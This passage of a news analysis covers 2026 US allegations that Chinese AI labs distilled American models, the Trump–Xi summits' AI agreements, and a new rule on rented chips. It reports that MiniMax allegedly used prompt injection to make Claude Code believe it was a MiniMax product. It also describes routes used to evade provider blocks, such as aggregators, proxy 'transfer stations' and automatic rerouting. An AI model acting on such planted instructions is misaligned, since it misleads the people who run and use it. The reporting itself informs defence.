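|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics; data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation for its models |
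| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Billions of tokens of data |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. Some requests went directly to the American developers' APIs and some through cloud companies. Others went through aggregators, which offer many developers' models over one connection and automatically hide data about the user. The companies also used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which got around the ban on customers in China. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another.

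The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed price, so a team that uses it constantly pays much less per answer than a customer who pays by the token. This makes buying answers attractive even to a lab with a fair number of chips. The practice also leaves a trace, and the agencies told American companies to look for accounts whose usage is far out of proportion to their subscription, or that reach maximum usage from the first day.

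Their most unusual advice was to alter answers subtly when a company suspects distillation. A student model learns its teacher's mistakes, so slightly worse answers would harm it without revealing that the company had noticed. But the company will sometimes give bad answers to honest customers it wrongly suspects. The agencies also reported that Chinese developers already checked the quality of the answers they received to detect such defences, so the tactic may not work for long.

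### How much the advisory added

The advisory named companies, models and dates, which the April memo had not. Some of the advisory's details would be hard to explain as ordinary use. For example, MiniMax allegedly used prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input) to try to convince the coding tool Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

Some of the dates also conflict. The NSA, CISA and FBI listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those 12 models existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged period had ended. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions and got the end date wrong. But the original R1, which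 sent American technology shares down, cannot have learned from models released after it. Few models on the list besides OpenAI's GPT-4 family came out early enough, and DeepSeek had already told *Nature*'s referees that it did not copy reasoning examples from OpenAI.

The list for Moonshot has a different problem. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on, so using its outputs does not obviously violate anything. According to the entry on MiniMax, the company used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but using a coding tool to write code is not necessarily distillation.

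The charge could still be true, but this suggests that the agencies put together material of uneven quality, with some lines better supported than others.

The agencies also made a much stronger claim than Kratsios had. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was "not a supplement" to these companies' model development "but the critical core of it". Scale alone is not enough to show this, because the volume of distilled text does not indicate how good the models would have been without it. Helen Toner and Nathan Lambert had both looked at the companies' evidence and doubted that distillation was the main reason for Chinese progress. The advisory adds examples, but it does not compare the models with ones trained without distilled text, which would settle the question.

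The agencies' argument about cost is more persuasive. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the distilled data. If DeepSeek did use such data, the agencies are right, because an American company had paid to develop the model that produced it.

The new political element was the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability of about 55 to 80%, so if the agencies followed that convention, they were far from certain. Being aware of distillation is also less than directing or supporting it. In 2015 Xi promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" commercial hacking, and a government that only knows about distillation has arguably done neither. Still, the phrase made the dispute more clearly a matter for the two presidents, because a government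 that knows what its companies are doing can tell them to stop.

The agencies had also done part of what the model theft bill would require by publishing names, methods and a judgement about Beijing's role. They could do this without Congress. But an advisory is only a warning, and it does not freeze a named company's property or stop anyone from selling to it.

### Beijing's reply and the repeated timing

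China answered the next day much as it had in April. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", Chan reported. She attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and called for more cooperation. The Americans had given specifics this time, but her published remarks did not address the transfer stations, the shared subscriptions or any of the six companies.

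On the day the advisory came out in September, Bessent, the chief negotiator on AI, told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." He was due to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng less than two weeks later to prepare for the summit, with AI on the agenda. His public remark made it harder to believe that the officials negotiating with China wanted the subject kept quiet, as had seemed possible in the spring.

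The advisory came 16 days before Xi arrived at the White House, and the April memo had come three weeks before Trump met Xi in Beijing. The Straits Times noted the repetition and listed copying among the disputes hanging over the talks. Two cases are weak evidence of a strategy, and the three agencies may have published the advisory when they finished it. But the White House evidently judged, correctly, that such an accusation would not endanger a state visit.

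### What the Washington summit produced on AI

Xi's three-day visit was his first to Washington in more than a decade. On 24 September, Trump said that he and Xi would discuss security, technology and AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two seemed to disagree about AI. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and ten days before the summit he had called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax". Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

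The White House published the summit's results late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report, quotes the part on AI. According to the White House, the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November, and had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

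In the fact sheet, "super intelligence" means AI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and he wanted American documents to use it. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An AI incident can happen without such systems, but a reader who took the fact sheet literally could think the two governments had set up a hotline for a future technology.

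Press accounts of the summit differed more in tone than in substance. CBS News led with the agreement on an AI communication channel but also reported no major breakthroughs, while ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), which carried a Manila Times story, described the visit as marked "more by pomp than substance". These accounts can both be right, because the governments had agreed to create a channel without publishing how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

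Even so, the result was firmer than May's. After the Beijing summit, only China had formally announced an AI dialogue. In September, the American fact sheet included the dialogue, and both governments announced the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This fits with an AI channel, because one fear before the summit was that a government might mistake an accident involving AI for an attack and have only minutes to decide how to respond.

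The dialogue had not begun by mid-July, as Bessent had suggested in May that it could. The fact sheet's phrase "next exchange" implies that at least one exchange had now taken place. This was most likely Bessent's meeting with He Lifeng the weekend before the summit, where Bessent focused on creating the channel. If that meeting counts, the dialogue began about two months late, between economic officials.

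Yonhap's account of the fact sheet mentions neither distillation nor chips. It covers coal purchases, tariff cuts, Iran, the two trade and investment boards, and rare earths, shipments of which the governments were still working to bring back to "appropriate levels". The accusation had again come shortly before a summit and was absent from the reported results. This time the omission is harder to attribute to a crowded agenda or a lack of evidence, since AI was one of the main subjects and the agencies had just published a long document on it.

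The new emergency channel was not well suited to the dispute. Such a line is useful when one government needs to tell the other quickly that a sudden event was not an attack, but distillation goes on for months, and the affected company often learns about it afterwards. The dialogue on risks and benefits was a better fit, because Americans could argue there that a copied model without the original's safeguards is a risk to both countries, though nothing published in September shows that they did.

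### Shenzhen and a two-month extension

The main parts of the Busan truce were due to expire on 9 and 10 November, about a week before Trump travelled to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Neither the Beijing nor the Washington summit had produced a long extension. China suspended its 24% additional tariff on American goods for another two months from 10 November and left a separate 10% tariff in force, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin Talks* (2026). China also extended the pause in its rare-earth controls, only until January.

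At Busan, the two sides had agreed to a one-year truce. With a two-month extension, Beijing kept most of the calm and regained the ability to threaten rare-earth supplies early in the new year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary and not a strong source, reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce that would now expire in January. If they meant the whole truce, Washington's affiliates rule also stayed suspended.

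Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability". Xi now described that relationship as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House had added fairness and reciprocity to the Chinese phrase in May, and by November both governments were using the longer version, so either could cite it when criticizing the other.

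China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found that the meeting had not changed tariffs. On AI, BigGo Finance reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, though he didn't define it. Given how Trump uses the word, he may only have meant AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, suggests they remained as far apart on rules as they were in September.

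Bessent again reported the most specific result. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was far wider than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It was also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without making it, as when an officer has a few seconds to approve a target chosen by software. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

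The leaders' talks in Shenzhen were probably the exchange that the September fact sheet had promised by November, as Yonhap had expected. If so, the AI dialogue had by then consisted of conversations among presidents and economic officials. The technical experts whom Melanie Hart and Matt Sheehan had wanted included, and who would be needed to compare safety tests, had no visible part in it.

### The November rule on rented chips

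While the presidents were meeting in Shenzhen, a new American restriction on AI chips took effect. Until then, a Chinese lab could use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. It could rent time on chips in another country, send its training program there over the internet and download the finished model. Controls on exports to China did not prevent this because the chips never entered the country.

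The new rule covers this arrangement. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials therefore consider who is using the chips as well as where they are. The January rule for the H200 had moved a little in this direction by requiring exporters to list remote users in China and several other places. But that requirement was a condition on sales to Chinese buyers, while the November rule also covers data centres owned by companies elsewhere.

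The rule was probably not a sudden response to anything that happened in Shenzhen, although the administration could have delayed it by a week. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had called the export rules full of loopholes. She cited the Commerce Department's May guidance, which was meant to keep Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through affiliates abroad, The Next Web reported. By mid-September the government was already considering limits on remote access, according to The Straits Times.

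The licence requirement could matter a great deal to the labs accused of distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November, cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. It may keep some access, because the government may approve some data centres.

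As a rough calculation, suppose a lab releases a model every six months, each equally close to the American frontier on the day it appears. The lab's newest model is then three months old on average. If the lab released one a year instead, the average would be six months, so it would typically be three months further behind the frontier even though each release was as good as before. Just before a new release, it would be six months further behind than at the same point in the old schedule. American officials usually put the gap between the two countries' models at a few months, so this would be a large change. It could be larger if less computing power also made each model worse.

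The rule also makes distillation more tempting, because it leaves Chinese labs with less computing power. The September advisory made it less tempting by helping American companies cut off the cheap subscriptions and hidden routes. Tom Uren had criticised the White House in April for leaving chip controls out of its response to distillation, but by late November it was attempting both chip controls and direct measures against distillation.

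Chris McGuire had observed in May that the administration had not tightened its AI chip controls since taking office, and analysts generally attributed this to Trump's fear of losing access to rare earths. The November rule broke that pattern, though the fear should have been at least as strong then, when China had just shortened the truce to two months. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the détente. Yet on the day the rule took effect, Xi said that relations had "generally maintained a stable and positive trajectory". Beijing may have been saving its response for January, or Washington may have overestimated all year how much harm it would suffer for imposing a technology measure.

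China Briefing reported on 2 November that Beijing had proposed its own export curbs on AI technology, along with pharmaceutical and solar technology. In April, Beijing had blocked the sale of Manus to Meta on similar grounds, and a general rule would make such cases easier to decide. Such a rule would also be a sign that Chinese officials believe their companies have AI technology worth protecting, which is hard to reconcile with the American claim that copying is central to those companies' work.

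### Unfinished business in December

Trump had approved H200 sales to China a year earlier, but they did not become a steady trade, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip there. Together with the new rule, this left Chinese labs worse off than in May. They could not rely on importing H200s, and the foreign data centres where they had been renting better chips might now need an American licence to serve them. They still had domestic chips, stockpiled chips and an unknown number of smuggled ones.

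In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the model theft bill unanimously in April. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version in June as an amendment to a larger bill. Lawmakers often attach measures to bills that Congress is determined to pass, usually the annual defence bill. On 3 December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls for that bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The headline suggests that members wanted to know Trump's view first. Scott Kennedy had predicted before the Beijing summit that such measures would not advance without the administration's support. Because Congress had not yet acted, Trump still had something to offer Xi or withhold from him.

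He may be able to use it soon. In September the two leaders confirmed that they would meet for a fourth time in 2026 at a summit in the United States, which will host the G20 on 14 and 15 December. China's suspension of its 24% tariff expires less than four weeks later.
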